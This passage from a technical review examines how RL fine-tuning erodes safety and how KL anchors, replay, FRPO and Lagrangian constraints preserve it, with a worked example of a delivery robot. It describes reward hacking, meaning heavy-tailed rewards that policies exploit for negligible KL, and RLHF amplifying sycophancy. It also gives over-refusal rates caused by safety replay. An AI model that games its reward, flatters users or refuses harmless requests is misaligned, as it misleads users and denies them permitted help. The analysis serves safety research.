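Averaging over the steps of an episode can also hide a change, because small differences in action may add up to a large difference in the states the policy reaches. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows this with a simulated insulin controller for people with type 1 diabetes. The controller's reward prioritized the cost of insulin, while the researchers scored the patients' health separately. One policy took actions close to the starting policy's and typically gave only slightly less insulin, yet it left glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

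Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalizing changes in a policy's actions with penalizing changes in the states and actions it visits. On their health score, in thousands, the starting policy got −72.6. The best-tuned KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, with a wide spread between runs, and the best KL penalty on visited states and actions gave −48.9. With no penalty, the score fell to −599. They also prove that almost none of the possible penalties on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in the true objective. Both rewards in this example were hand-written, so it supports the mechanism but does not test a preference reward. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two penalties are the same.

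They also suggest replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster when a rare behaviour becomes common. If the delivery robot went from speeding in 1 episode in 1,000 to speeding in every episode, the KL divergence would be 6.9 and the chi-squared divergence 999.

### When huge rewards cost almost no KL

The derivation of the best policy assumed that Z is finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines rewards for which Z is infinite. It treats the reward that training maximises as true utility, which the designers care about, plus an error. If the reward has a heavy tail, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, with no more true utility than the starting policy.

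A reward has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Formally, if F(x) is that chance under the first-stage policy, exp(ax) × F(x) grows without limit for every a > 0. Suppose the average reward starts at zero. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Choose a gain c and a threshold t that is much larger than c.
2. Raise the total probability of rewards above t to c/t, scaling up each of those outcomes by the same factor, and scale down everything else.
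3. The average reward rises by roughly c or more, because an outcome worth at least t now happens with probability c/t.
4. For large t, the KL cost is at most about (c/t) × log(1/F(t)).
5. With a heavy tail, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the cost approaches zero as t rises. The gain does not.

For example, let c be 10 and let F(t) be 1/t³. At a threshold of 1,000, the new policy produces a one-in-a-billion outcome 1% of the time, and the KL divergence is 0.15 nats. At a threshold of 1,000,000, it is 0.0003 nats. If F(t) had a light tail such as exp(−t), the same gain would require about 10 nats at either threshold. If true utility has a light tail, it can change only slightly when the KL divergence is tiny, so nearly all of the extra reward comes from error.

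The bound on violation rates still holds under this result, so a policy that has moved by 0.0003 nats speeds in fewer than 0.2% of episodes. But the bound limits only how often violations happen, not how bad they are. The result's proof works for any heavy-tailed quantity, so if the damage from accidents has a heavy tail, expected damage can rise without limit while the KL divergence stays near zero. A cost function that counts speeding steps avoids this problem because each episode has a limited number of steps.

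Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. With an ordinary KL penalty, they think it more likely that reward and KL both grow. They worry more about training that holds the KL near a fixed target. A bounded reward rules the problem out, but clipping a reward whose large values matter can create a new error.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result when they fed random text to the larger model. An adversarial search found text with a higher reward, but producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and both models are small by current standards.

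If the error and true utility are independent and both have light tails, weakening the penalty can increase true utility without limit. Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems to fail in practice. The delivery robot's reward is always 0 or 1, so it has no heavy tail, but dependence between error and utility still leads the robot to speed in 96% of episodes.

### When reward and safety are unrelated

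Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, identify a condition under which penalised fine-tuning leaves safety unchanged. They study verifiable rewards, which are 1 when a program confirms that a mathematical answer or a piece of code is correct, and 0 otherwise. They model text generation as picking one of a finite number of response patterns and then writing the words. For a given prompt, each pattern has a fixed chance g of being correct and a fixed chance s of being safe, and training changes only how often the language model picks each pattern.

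The best policy then reweights the patterns by exp(g/β), and the average safety changes by

Cov(s, exp(g/β)) / E[exp(g/β)],

with both terms calculated under the starting policy. Cho and colleagues state this as an upper bound on the size of the change, but their proof shows that it is the exact change. If s and g are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same.

For the delivery robot, s is 1 for a compliant episode and 0 for a speeding one, and the preference reward replaces g. The formula gives a loss of 0.63 percentage points at a β of 0.5 and 95.6 points at 0.1, matching the table above. So the theorem gives the size of the loss but doesn't limit it. A second result covers the worst case, in which safety and reward are dependent, and caps the change at the square root of the chi-squared divergence. For the robot, this cap is 20 points at a β of 0.5, about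 thirty times the actual loss. At 0.1 the cap is about 3,000 points, which rules nothing out because a rate can't change by more than 100 points.

Cho and colleagues tested Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on five sets of harmful prompts, before and after training on mathematics or code. The share of harmful answers, averaged over models and prompt sets, fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and rose by about 25 points after fine-tuning on example answers.

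The average includes models that had little safety to lose. On the largest set, with 1,000 prompts, one mathematics model gave harmful answers 62.6% of the time before training and 52.6% or 38.0% after it, depending on the training run. The instruction-tuned models are closer to a policy with a completed safety stage, and on the same prompts they got worse:

| Starting model | Second stage | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
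|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, instruction-tuned | code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| 7B, instruction-tuned | mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| 32B, instruction-tuned | mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |

The two increases for the 7B model could be due to chance. The increase for the 32B model is too large for that, although its rate changed by at most 2.5 points on the other four sets, which are much smaller.

The KL penalty probably explains little of the preserved safety. The researchers set β to 0.0001 for the 7B models and 0.001 for the 32B model. At 0.001, the best policy multiplies the odds of a pattern that always succeeds, relative to one that always fails, by exp(1000), so it would solve practically every training problem that the starting policy had any chance of solving. Yet training raised the 32B model's score on a standard mathematics test only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The training recipe included early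 stopping, and a short run that barely changes the model is a simpler explanation for preserved safety than independence.

The theorem also treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them. Sharing weights may be why arithmetic training weakened refusals in Lu and colleagues' experiment despite a KL penalty. Independence between reward and safety is therefore not enough to protect prompts outside the training data.

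A preference reward is also less likely than an engineered one to be independent of safety. A program that checks arithmetic has nothing to score in a harmful request, but a preference reward scores every answer and every episode. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies the same covariance formula to learned rewards and sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with a user's false belief. Sycophancy rises when the answers that agree have a higher average of exp(r/β) than the answers that correct the user. If raters like agreement, the reward model learns to favour it. In the paper's experiments, such gaps in reward were common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration tested. Raters who like quick deliveries would create the same kind of gap for the robot.

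Checking average rewards is not enough to rule this out, because the exponential gives the highest rewards so much weight. Suppose 99 in 100 speeding episodes score 1 unit below a compliant episode, perhaps because they look jerky, and the other is a very fast delivery that scores 3 units above. On average, speeding scores almost a unit worse than complying. At a β of 1, fine-tuning would cut the odds of speeding by more than 40%. At 0.5 it would quadruple them, and at 0.2 the robot would speed in 97% of episodes.

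Engineers could look for such a gap before fine-tuning by scoring episodes from the first-stage policy. But a sample of 10,000 episodes would contain about ten with speeding, with a 90% chance that none of them would be the spectacular kind.

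## Anchoring to the first-stage policy in practice

A KL penalty is only one way to hold a policy near its starting point, and each of the alternatives protects something different.

### What engineers can anchor

| Anchor | What training penalises | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Output distribution (the KL penalty) | Behaviour that the first-stage policy would rarely produce | Situations the new policy meets during fine-tuning |
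| Imitation of old samples | Failure to reproduce what the first-stage policy does | Situations in the fine-tuning data |
| Logits | Changes in the raw scores the network gives each possible output | Stored prompts |
| Replayed safety examples | Failure to give a stored safe answer | Stored prompts |

Safe EWC uses elastic weight consolidation, which anchors the network's weights instead of its behaviour. Of the anchors in the table, only replayed examples do not depend on the first-stage policy being safe, because someone supplies the correct answers.

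Imitating old samples from π_ref, by raising their probability under π, amounts to minimising KL(π_ref ‖ π), whereas the usual penalty is on KL(π ‖ π_ref). The direction matters for rare violations. If the delivery robot goes from speeding in 1 of 1,000 episodes to speeding in half of them, the usual divergence is 2.8 nats and the imitation version is 0.7. If the first-stage policy never sped at all, the usual divergence would be infinite, while the imitation version would still be 0.7. Imitation penalises the loss of compliant episodes, whatever replaces them. It therefore lacks the one absolute guarantee of a limit on the usual divergence, which is that behaviour with zero probability under the first-stage policy keeps zero probability.

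Cautious training settings also act as an anchor. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kwak, Alssum et al., 2025) found that when a language model loses safety during fine-tuning on harmless data, the cause is often a poorly chosen learning rate, batch size or number of gradient steps rather than an unavoidable trade-off.

### Making the first stage harder to undo

Staying close to the first-stage policy helps only if the policies close to it are safe. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* therefore changes the first stage. Its method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), looks for a policy whose safety reward stays high even after the most damaging fine-tuning that a KL budget allows. Write π₀ for the model before safety training, π for the policy that safety training produces, and Q for the policy after later fine-tuning. FRPO chooses π to maximise

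min E_Q[r] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the minimum covers every Q whose divergence from π, KL(Q ‖ π), averages at most ρ over the prompts.

The worst Q has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, with the sign of the reward reversed:

Q*(y) = π(y) × exp(−r(y)/λ) / Z.

Here λ is the price of a nat at which Q* uses up the budget ρ, and Z normalises the probabilities as before. Substituting Q* into the objective and treating λ as a fixed setting gives, apart from a constant,

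−λ log E_π[exp(−r/λ)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the entropic risk. For a very large λ it equals the average reward, and for a small λ it depends mostly on the worst answers. Suppose the delivery robot's first-stage reward is 1 for a compliant episode and 0 for a speeding one. Speeding in 1 of 1,000 episodes lowers the average reward by 0.001. At a λ of 0.2, it lowers the entropic risk by 0.0275, so removing the remaining violations in the first stage raises the entropic risk about 27 times as much as it raises the average reward.

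The researchers built FRPO on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. They trained models with both methods on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, using a safety reward of 1 minus the average of two automated harmfulness scores. They kept every model about 0.1 nats per token from its starting point, and both methods' models were equally safe at the end of this stage.

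The models were then fine-tuned on example answers to general instructions or to mathematics problems. The safety reward fell as the models moved away from the first-stage policy. GRPO kept the higher safety reward while the KL divergence was small, because it maximises the average, but had the lower one as the divergence grew. A λ of 0.2 worked well for both Mistral and Qwen, and much smaller values did worse.

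To see how far ordinary fine-tuning moves a model, the researchers sampled 48 combinations of data, learning rate and other settings for Mistral. Most left the model between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token from the first-stage policy. Beyond 0.3, helpfulness collapsed, so a developer would probably discard the model. Within this range, FRPO kept more of the safety reward than GRPO. FRPO models also refused more harmful requests after both kinds of fine-tuning, and Mistral gained most when the new task was mathematics. The FRPO models learned the new task just as well. After the mathematics training, Mistral scored 56.2% on the problems with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO.

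A model can easily look safe by failing to learn the new task. The same comparison included a Llama model trained to resist tampering. During the mathematics fine-tuning, its helpfulness score dropped to about 0.1, and its harmfulness score also fell.

The KL distances in this study are per token. At 0.3 nats per token, a 100-token answer is 30 nats from the first-stage policy, which is far too much to limit how often a 1-in-1,000 violation happens, so the KL distance alone cannot explain why the models stayed safe. A likelier reason is that ordinary fine-tuning does not search for the worst policy within that distance. The researchers also used the per-token figure to predict the best λ, although the theory's budget ρ applies to a whole answer. Their predicted range of 0.09 to 0.35 includes 0.2, but this is weak evidence for the theory.

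In the experiment closest to a switch of rewards, the second stage used reinforcement learning on 15,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with a helpfulness reward model and no safety reward. The same reward model had scored the harmless prompts in the first stage, so the second stage mainly changed the prompts and dropped the safety score, much as engineers might drop a collision penalty. Every model became less safe. Answers grew longer, and those to harmful requests became more detailed.

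Models trained with a smaller λ stayed safer but became slightly less helpful. Among GRPO and the FRPO models with a λ between 0.2 and 2, no model beat another on both measures. In this setting, FRPO let the researchers choose a different balance between safety and helpfulness, but it did not improve the balance.

Some choices in the first stage, safety training, affected safety only in the second stage. FRPO estimates a logarithm from eight answers per prompt, which introduces a bias. Correcting the bias made no visible difference during safety training, but it slowed the loss of safety in the second stage. Models trained with a weaker KL penalty in the first stage also kept more of their safety in the second, as long as the penalty was not weak enough to harm helpfulness. A strong penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy, which leaves less room to find one that stays safe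 through the second stage.

The researchers also tested whether FRPO preserves mathematical skill. The first-stage reward was a hand-written program that checked the format and final answer of each solution. The models reached about 73% on a standard mathematics test. After training on example code, the GRPO model fell to 42.3% and the best FRPO model to 64.5%, while their coding scores were nearly equal. The first-stage reward was closer to an engineered reward than the one in the safety experiments, but the second stage again had no preference reward. The best λ was 2, ten times the value for safety, because the rewards varied about ten times as much. A λ that works for one engineered reward may therefore be wrong for another.

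When combined with replay, FRPO kept more of the safety reward than the other methods compared. For replay, each trained model wrote new answers to 5% of the safety prompts, and these were mixed into the mathematics data.

### Replaying safe answers or copying old logits

Stored safety prompts can anchor the model in two ways. Training can teach the model to give a supplied answer to each prompt, or it can keep the model's logits on that answer close to their earlier values (logit distillation). *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) tested the two methods separately and together.

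They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and trained each model on three harmless tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and they added the same 500 stored prompts to each. Of these, 350 were harmful requests paired with refusals, and 150 were harmless requests that looked suspicious, paired with helpful answers.

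The table shows the results after the last task, averaged over three task orders. Attack success is the share of 240 harmful requests that drew a harmful answer, according to an automated judge. Over-refusal is the share of 500 harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused.

| Training | Mistral, attack success | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, attack success | Llama, over-refusal |
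|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Tasks and logit distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Tasks and supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tasks and both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Logit distillation kept both models close to their original behavior, including its faults. Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three-quarters of the harmless ones. Supplied answers made Mistral far safer than before fine-tuning, but it then refused two-thirds of the harmless requests. On an easier set of harmless requests, Llama refused only 4.8% before fine-tuning. Supplied answers raised that rate to 24.9%, while distillation kept it about the same, at 4.5%.

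None of this showed up in the task scores. Mistral's average score for code ranged only from 53.2 to 54.1 across the four kinds of training. An engineer who measured adaptation by performance on the new tasks would miss replay's side effect, which was that the model refused more harmless requests outside those tasks. The size of this effect depended on the mix of stored prompts. When Mistral was tested in two task orders with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, over-refusal fell by 11 to 15 points and attack success rose by 1 to 6.

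The order of the tasks also affected Llama's attack success rate, which ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% across all six orders after training on the tasks alone. Science questions raised the rate to 10.4% when they came first, but the runs that ended with them finished at 47.7% on average. A safety test after one round of fine-tuning is therefore a poor predictor of safety after the next.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also measured how far training had rotated the refusal direction, a pattern in the network's internal activity that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. In Mistral, distillation preserved this direction almost perfectly, with a cosine of 0.976 to the original. Training on supplied answers rotated it to a cosine of 0.718 but produced a much safer model than distillation did. Task training alone rotated the direction by about as much and made the model less safe. Engineers who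 anchor this direction could therefore keep it intact without getting a safe model.

SafeLoRA projects the weight changes onto directions associated with the original safety training. On Llama, it reduced the attack success rate from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal from 11.1% to 43.7%. The same setting did not help on Mistral.

The second stages in this study used example answers and no reward, so the results compare anchors but don't test a switch to a preference reward. The harmful requests were fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapted to the model would probably succeed more than 1% of the time. Even 1%, which is two or three of the 240 requests, is too many for a hard constraint.

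### An anchored driving planner

*Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes TrajHF, which used an imitation anchor to make a driving planner more aggressive. The planner is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a planned path in small steps. In the first stage it imitated 6 million samples of ordinary human driving, so there was no engineered reward to replace.

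The second stage used about 67,000 frames of aggressive human driving. Suitable situations came from cases where a human driver had taken over from the automated system, for example because it was too conservative. The reward increased as the planned path got closer to the aggressive driver's path. People had chosen the driving style, but the reward was a hand-written distance formula, not a model fitted to comparisons.

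The anchor rewarded the planner for giving high probability to paths sampled from a frozen copy of the first-stage policy. Li and colleagues varied its weight and measured the distance from the aggressive drivers' paths, both on average and for the best of several samples:

| Anchor weight | Average distance error | Best-sample distance error | Diversity of the planned paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.49 | 0.77 | 0.360 |
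| 0.1 | 1.18 | 0.75 | 0.360 |
| 0.01 | 1.13 | 0.81 | 0.337 |
| 0.001 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.255 |
| 0.0001 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 0.255 |
| 0 | 1.13 | 0.91 | 0.249 |

With the strongest anchor, the planner still achieved about 85% of the best reduction in average error, and its planned paths stayed as diverse as before. Changing the anchor weight below 0.001 made little difference. Li and colleagues used a weight of 0.001 for the human ratings, so the raters judged a planner that the anchor barely constrained.

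Five professional annotators compared the fine-tuned planner's paths with those of the first-stage planner, without knowing which was which. They judged the fine-tuned path to fit the aggressive style at least as well in 75% of comparisons, against 65% for ordinary supervised training on the same data. Both figures overstate the methods' advantage over the first-stage planner, because ties counted in their favour and the researchers had picked 199 scenes in which the first-stage planner clearly missed the desired style.

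Li and colleagues scored the fine-tuned planner on distance errors, diversity and style, but not on collisions. On ordinary driving, its average distance from the human path improved from 1.04 to 0.91, while its best-sample error worsened from 0.37 to 0.58. Leaving out collisions is a serious omission because, in one of their examples of a successful change, the fine-tuned planner passed vulnerable road users by moving into the opposite lane while a vehicle was in it. The first-stage planner had stayed behind them.

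The TrajHF paper reports a score of 94.0 on NAVSIM, a driving benchmark that measures collisions and time to collision, and cites it as evidence that TrajHF preserves key planning constraints. But that score comes from a separate training run that did not use the company data used for the aggressive planner. It also depends on a filter that picks one path from 100 candidates. The paper gives no NAVSIM score for the planner after aggressive fine-tuning, so the anchor's effect on safety is unknown.

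### An anchored robot policy

In the robotics experiment, *FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) trained diffusion policies for simulated robots by imitation. A person then compared pairs of single states. *FDPP* fitted a Bradley-Terry reward to 1,024 such pairs for each task and fine-tuned the policies on it using PPO with a KL penalty. This preference reward did not include the original task, so the penalty was the only part of the objective that protected it.

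In one task, the robot had to push a T-shaped block to a target, and the new preference was to keep out of one corner of the workspace. The success rate fell from 98% to 90%, and the average run grew from 58 to 120 steps, because the robot had to take a longer route. In a block-stacking task, preferences for neater stacks raised the success rate from 88% to 92% or 96%, since a well-placed block is also less likely to fall.

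For the pushing task, Chen and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty from 0.5 down to zero. The robot barely changed its behaviour when the weight was large. When the weight was very small, the robot followed the preference, but its success rate dropped sharply. The weight had a less regular effect on stacking.

Chen and colleagues did not measure collisions, contact forces or any other safety rule that the first-stage policy already followed. The nearest thing to a safety constraint is the forbidden corner, which was new in the second stage. They describe their figures for it as the share of runs that entered the corner, which would mean that fine-tuning raised the share from 0% to 100%. But they also report longer routes and describe the change as successful, which suggests that the label is reversed and the figures are the share of runs that avoided the corner.

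On that reading, the first-stage policy entered the corner in every run, and a strong anchor would have preserved that behaviour. The preference reward was close to zero in places the first-stage policy had not visited, so if part of a forbidden area lay there, neither the reward nor the labelled comparisons would have kept the robot out.

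## Lagrangian constraints

A KL penalty applies to every departure from the first-stage policy, whether the robot speeds or takes smoother turns, while a Lagrangian constraint penalizes only unsafe events. The constraint requires a cost function that stays in place when engineers replace the reward, and a limit d on the average cost.

### The objective and the training loop

With the KL penalty still in place, the task is to

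maximise E[r] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[c] ≤ d.

The Lagrangian moves the constraint into the objective, using a multiplier λ that is never negative:

L(π, λ) = E[r] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ × (E[c] − d).

Training looks for the policy that maximises L against the λ that minimises it. If a policy exceeds the budget, a larger λ always lowers L further, so no amount of reward can make up for the excess. If a policy is under budget, the minimising λ is zero and the penalty disappears. Training approaches this solution in small alternating steps:

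1. Copy the first-stage policy. Choose a budget d, a starting multiplier λ and a step size α.
2. Run the current policy on a batch of episodes and score each one with the preference reward and the cost.
3. Update the policy to raise the average of r − λc, minus the KL penalty.
4. Calculate the average cost C of the batch.
5. Replace λ with λ + α(C − d), or with zero if the result is negative.
6. Repeat from step 2.

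Step 3 is ordinary reinforcement learning on a modified reward, so engineers can add a multiplier to PPO or GRPO with few other changes.

### The delivery robot with a multiplier

For a fixed λ, the best policy has the same form as under a KL penalty alone, with r − λc in place of r:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β) / Z.

A speeding episode has a preference reward of 1 and a cost of 1, so its net reward is 1 − λ. With a β of 0.1, the formula gives these results:

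| λ | Net reward for speeding | Factor on the odds of speeding | Episodes with speeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 22,026 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1.23 | −0.23 | 0.1 | 0.01% |

When λ is 1, the penalty exactly cancels the raters' preference for speeding, and the robot returns to its first-stage rate of 1 in 1,000. A budget of 1 in 10,000 requires the odds to fall by a factor of ten, so (1 − λ)/0.1 = −2.3 and λ is 1.23.

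Without a multiplier, the KL penalty needed a β of 1.44 to keep the rate below 2 in 1,000, and a penalty that strong would also have limited harmless changes. With a multiplier, β can stay at 0.1, so the robot can still take the smoother turns that raters like.

The right multiplier depends on the scale of the reward. If engineers doubled every preference score, λ would have to be 2, and a λ of 1 would leave the robot speeding in 96% of episodes. A multiplier from the first stage may therefore be far too small in the second, so step 5 has to find a new one.

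### What the method guarantees

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* that if the optimal multiplier is positive, the best policy's expected cost equals the budget. This result concerns only the average cost.

It also holds only once training has found the solution. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that two versions of the alternating updates, which learn directly from human comparisons and harm labels, reach it. Their proof covers finite sets of states and actions, and policies with a separately adjustable probability for every action in every state. It does not cover large neural networks, which share weights between states. Even in theory, convergence is slow near the solution. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization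 with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) gives the standard rate as sublinear, so each halving of the remaining error takes more updates than the one before.

The guarantee applies only to the cost measured during training. If a learned cost misses some kind of harm, the policy can stay within its cost budget while causing that harm.

### Overshoot, oscillation and violations during training

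The multiplier responds to violations that have already happened. This can make the delivery robot alternate between speeding and not speeding, most clearly without a KL penalty. Its best policy then speeds in every episode if λ is below 1 and never speeds if λ is above 1. Suppose λ starts at 0, α is 0.1, and the policy adapts fully in each round. The robot speeds in every episode for 11 rounds, while λ climbs to about 1.1, and then stops. But a robot that never speeds is only 0.001 under budget, so λ falls by 0.0001 per round. After about 990 rounds, λ drops below 1, the robot speeds in every episode for one round, and the cycle repeats.

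Averaged over a full cycle, the robot speeds in 1 of 1,000 episodes, which is exactly the budgeted rate. But no single policy in the cycle has that rate, and an engineer who stops training at the wrong point deploys a robot that always speeds.

With a KL penalty, the speeding rate changes gradually with λ instead of abruptly, but the multiplier still rises much faster than it falls. With an α of 2, it would jump from 0 to 1.9 in one round and take more than 450 rounds to fall to 1. In the meantime, the policy is more cautious than the budget requires. This can keep a real robot from doing its job, as may have happened with the Lagrangian methods in Coursey and colleagues' robot-arm experiment.

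Real policies also take many updates to adapt to a new λ. The multiplier keeps rising until the policy complies, and by then it is too high. The same delay as the multiplier falls lets violations return. Sampling noise adds to the swings. In a batch of 512 episodes, a robot that speeds at exactly the permitted rate has a 60% chance of showing no speeding, and a single speeding episode puts the batch at twice that rate.

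Violations during training are harmless in a simulator, where only the final policy matters, but they can hurt people when a robot learns among them. Engineers can start with a high multiplier so that early mistakes are more likely to be excess caution than speeding.

### Why a budget of zero is awkward

The method works poorly with a budget of zero, the natural choice for a hard constraint. If costs are never negative, their average can't fall below this budget, so step 5 can raise λ but never lower it. Every violation, and every false alarm in the cost signal, makes the policy permanently more cautious.

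The theory also fails when the budget is zero. Liu, Kline and Wei assume that some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin ξ (the Slater condition). The optimal multiplier is then at most the difference in reward between the best permitted policy and that safer policy, divided by ξ. A budget of zero leaves no margin, so the bound no longer applies. For the delivery robot with a β of 0.1, each tenfold cut in the budget adds 0.23 to λ. A rate of 1 in 1,000,000 requires a λ of 1.69, and no finite λ gives a rate of zero.

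### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought the Lagrangian method to language models in *Safe RLHF*. They asked crowdworkers to compare answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They learned the reward from the helpfulness comparisons, and the cost from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels. The cost is meant to be positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones.

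They first wrote down a hard constraint, under which every answer to every prompt would have a cost of zero or less. Because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce this, they limited the average cost instead. Their multiplier update is

ln λ_new = ln λ + α × λ × (C − d),

which keeps λ above zero. They also divided the policy update by 1 + λ and used a KL coefficient of 0.1, split between reward and cost. As a result, the KL penalty gets stronger relative to the helpfulness reward as λ rises, so the multiplier and the anchor tighten together.

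Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a model trained on example answers, in three rounds, collecting new comparisons in each and adding prompts from deliberate attacks in the second and third. On their test prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also rated the final model more helpful than the original by 364 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons between the two.

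The starting model had no safety training, so most of this experiment tests whether a constraint can make a model safe. The third round comes closer to testing whether a constraint can preserve existing safety, because the model was already fairly safe by then. Training made it more helpful while most of its answers stayed harmless. The reward and the cost in this round were both learned, and neither replaced an engineered reward.

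Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but fell short of the adaptive multiplier. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the optimal multiplier gives the same best policy, so the adaptive multiplier may have done better because it found a value between those tested, or because changing the weight during training helped.

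The way this cost is scaled weakens the constraint, because safe answers have negative costs that can offset harmful ones. The costs of Alpaca's answers were split almost evenly around zero, so a model like it could come close to a budget of zero while giving harmful answers about half the time. The researchers used a budget of zero in the first round and a stricter −3 in the next two.

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, relabelled answer pairs according to r − λc, trained a Llama model on them with DPO, and adjusted λ based on the resulting cost. The budget was zero. The setting they judged best met this budget on average, with a mean cost of −0.58 and a spread of ±16.70. However, if the spread is a standard deviation and the costs are normally distributed, about 49% of individual answers had costs above zero, on the harmful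 side. A higher λ lowered the average cost to −9.47 but also reduced the average reward from 4.26 to 2.90.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also argues that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet even its average constraint.

### Whether a fixed penalty guarantees more

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only to the excess over the budget:

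maximise E[r] − λ × max(E[c] − d, 0).

Suppose the reward's absolute value never exceeds R. Their theorem states that if λ is at least R/ε, the optimal policy exceeds the budget by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the budget. They argue that a Lagrangian approach cannot give such a guarantee.

The theorem holds because the optimal policy must score at least as well as the best policy within the budget, so its penalty can't exceed the extra reward it earns. If rewards run from 0 to R, the extra reward is at most R and the excess over the budget is at most R/λ. If rewards can be as low as −R, the extra reward can reach 2R, and λ must be twice as large as the theorem states.

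For the delivery robot, R is 1. The theorem guarantees a rate below 2 in 1,000 when λ is 1,000, but any λ above 1 is enough. Speeding adds 1 to an episode's reward, and beyond the budget the penalty exceeds that gain, so the best policy speeds in exactly 1 of 1,000 episodes. This threshold of 1 is the Lagrange multiplier from the earlier table. With a KL penalty and a budget of 1 in 10,000, the threshold is 1.23, which again equals the multiplier. Engineers who use a fixed penalty therefore still need to know roughly how large the multiplier is, but they can safely overestimate it. A λ of 5 would still give the permitted rate, whereas subtracting 5c from every episode's reward would push speeding far below it.

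This advantage depends on measuring the average cost accurately. In a batch of 512 episodes, one speeding episode puts the average over budget, so the penalty applies whenever the batch contains any speeding. A large λ then makes the robot overcautious after all.

Lagrangian training can match the guarantee when both methods get the same assumptions. The theorem assumes that training finds the optimal policy. If Lagrangian training also finds its optimum, then by Chittepu and colleagues' result, the expected cost stays within the budget, with no ε. Pandit and colleagues object that Lagrangian training meets the constraint only on average over many rounds, and that nobody can average the weights of large models from those rounds. The cycling robot has this problem, but it had no KL penalty. Pandit and colleagues use a KL penalty, which gives each λ a single best policy and makes averaging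 unnecessary.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the models they trained, because they used a moderate λ that they did not derive from R. For the delivery robot, a λ of 10 would guarantee only that the speeding rate stays below 10.1%. They state that their constraint applies to the expected cost, not to each answer. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the researchers had also replaced the cost model, so this comparison can't show that the penalty made the difference.

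### Calibrating the multiplier without retraining

Chittepu and colleagues leave the language model's weights unchanged and apply the multiplier when the model answers. They sample several answers to each of a small set of prompts, score them for reward and cost, and search for the λ at which the estimated average cost meets the budget. The search is easy because the average cost can only fall as λ rises. For each new prompt, the system generates N answers and returns the one with the highest r − λc (best-of-N). Developers who replace the preference reward would have to repeat the search but not the training.

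The researchers describe the calibrated λ as an exact solution for best-of-N. But best-of-N only approximates the policy in the formula, and it can be safer than that policy. Under the formula with a λ of 0, the delivery robot speeds in 96% of episodes. A robot that picked the best of 16 planned episodes from its first-stage policy would speed at most 1.6% of the time, because that is how often at least one of the 16 involves speeding. Choosing among N samples can raise the rate of any behaviour at most N-fold, whatever the reward.

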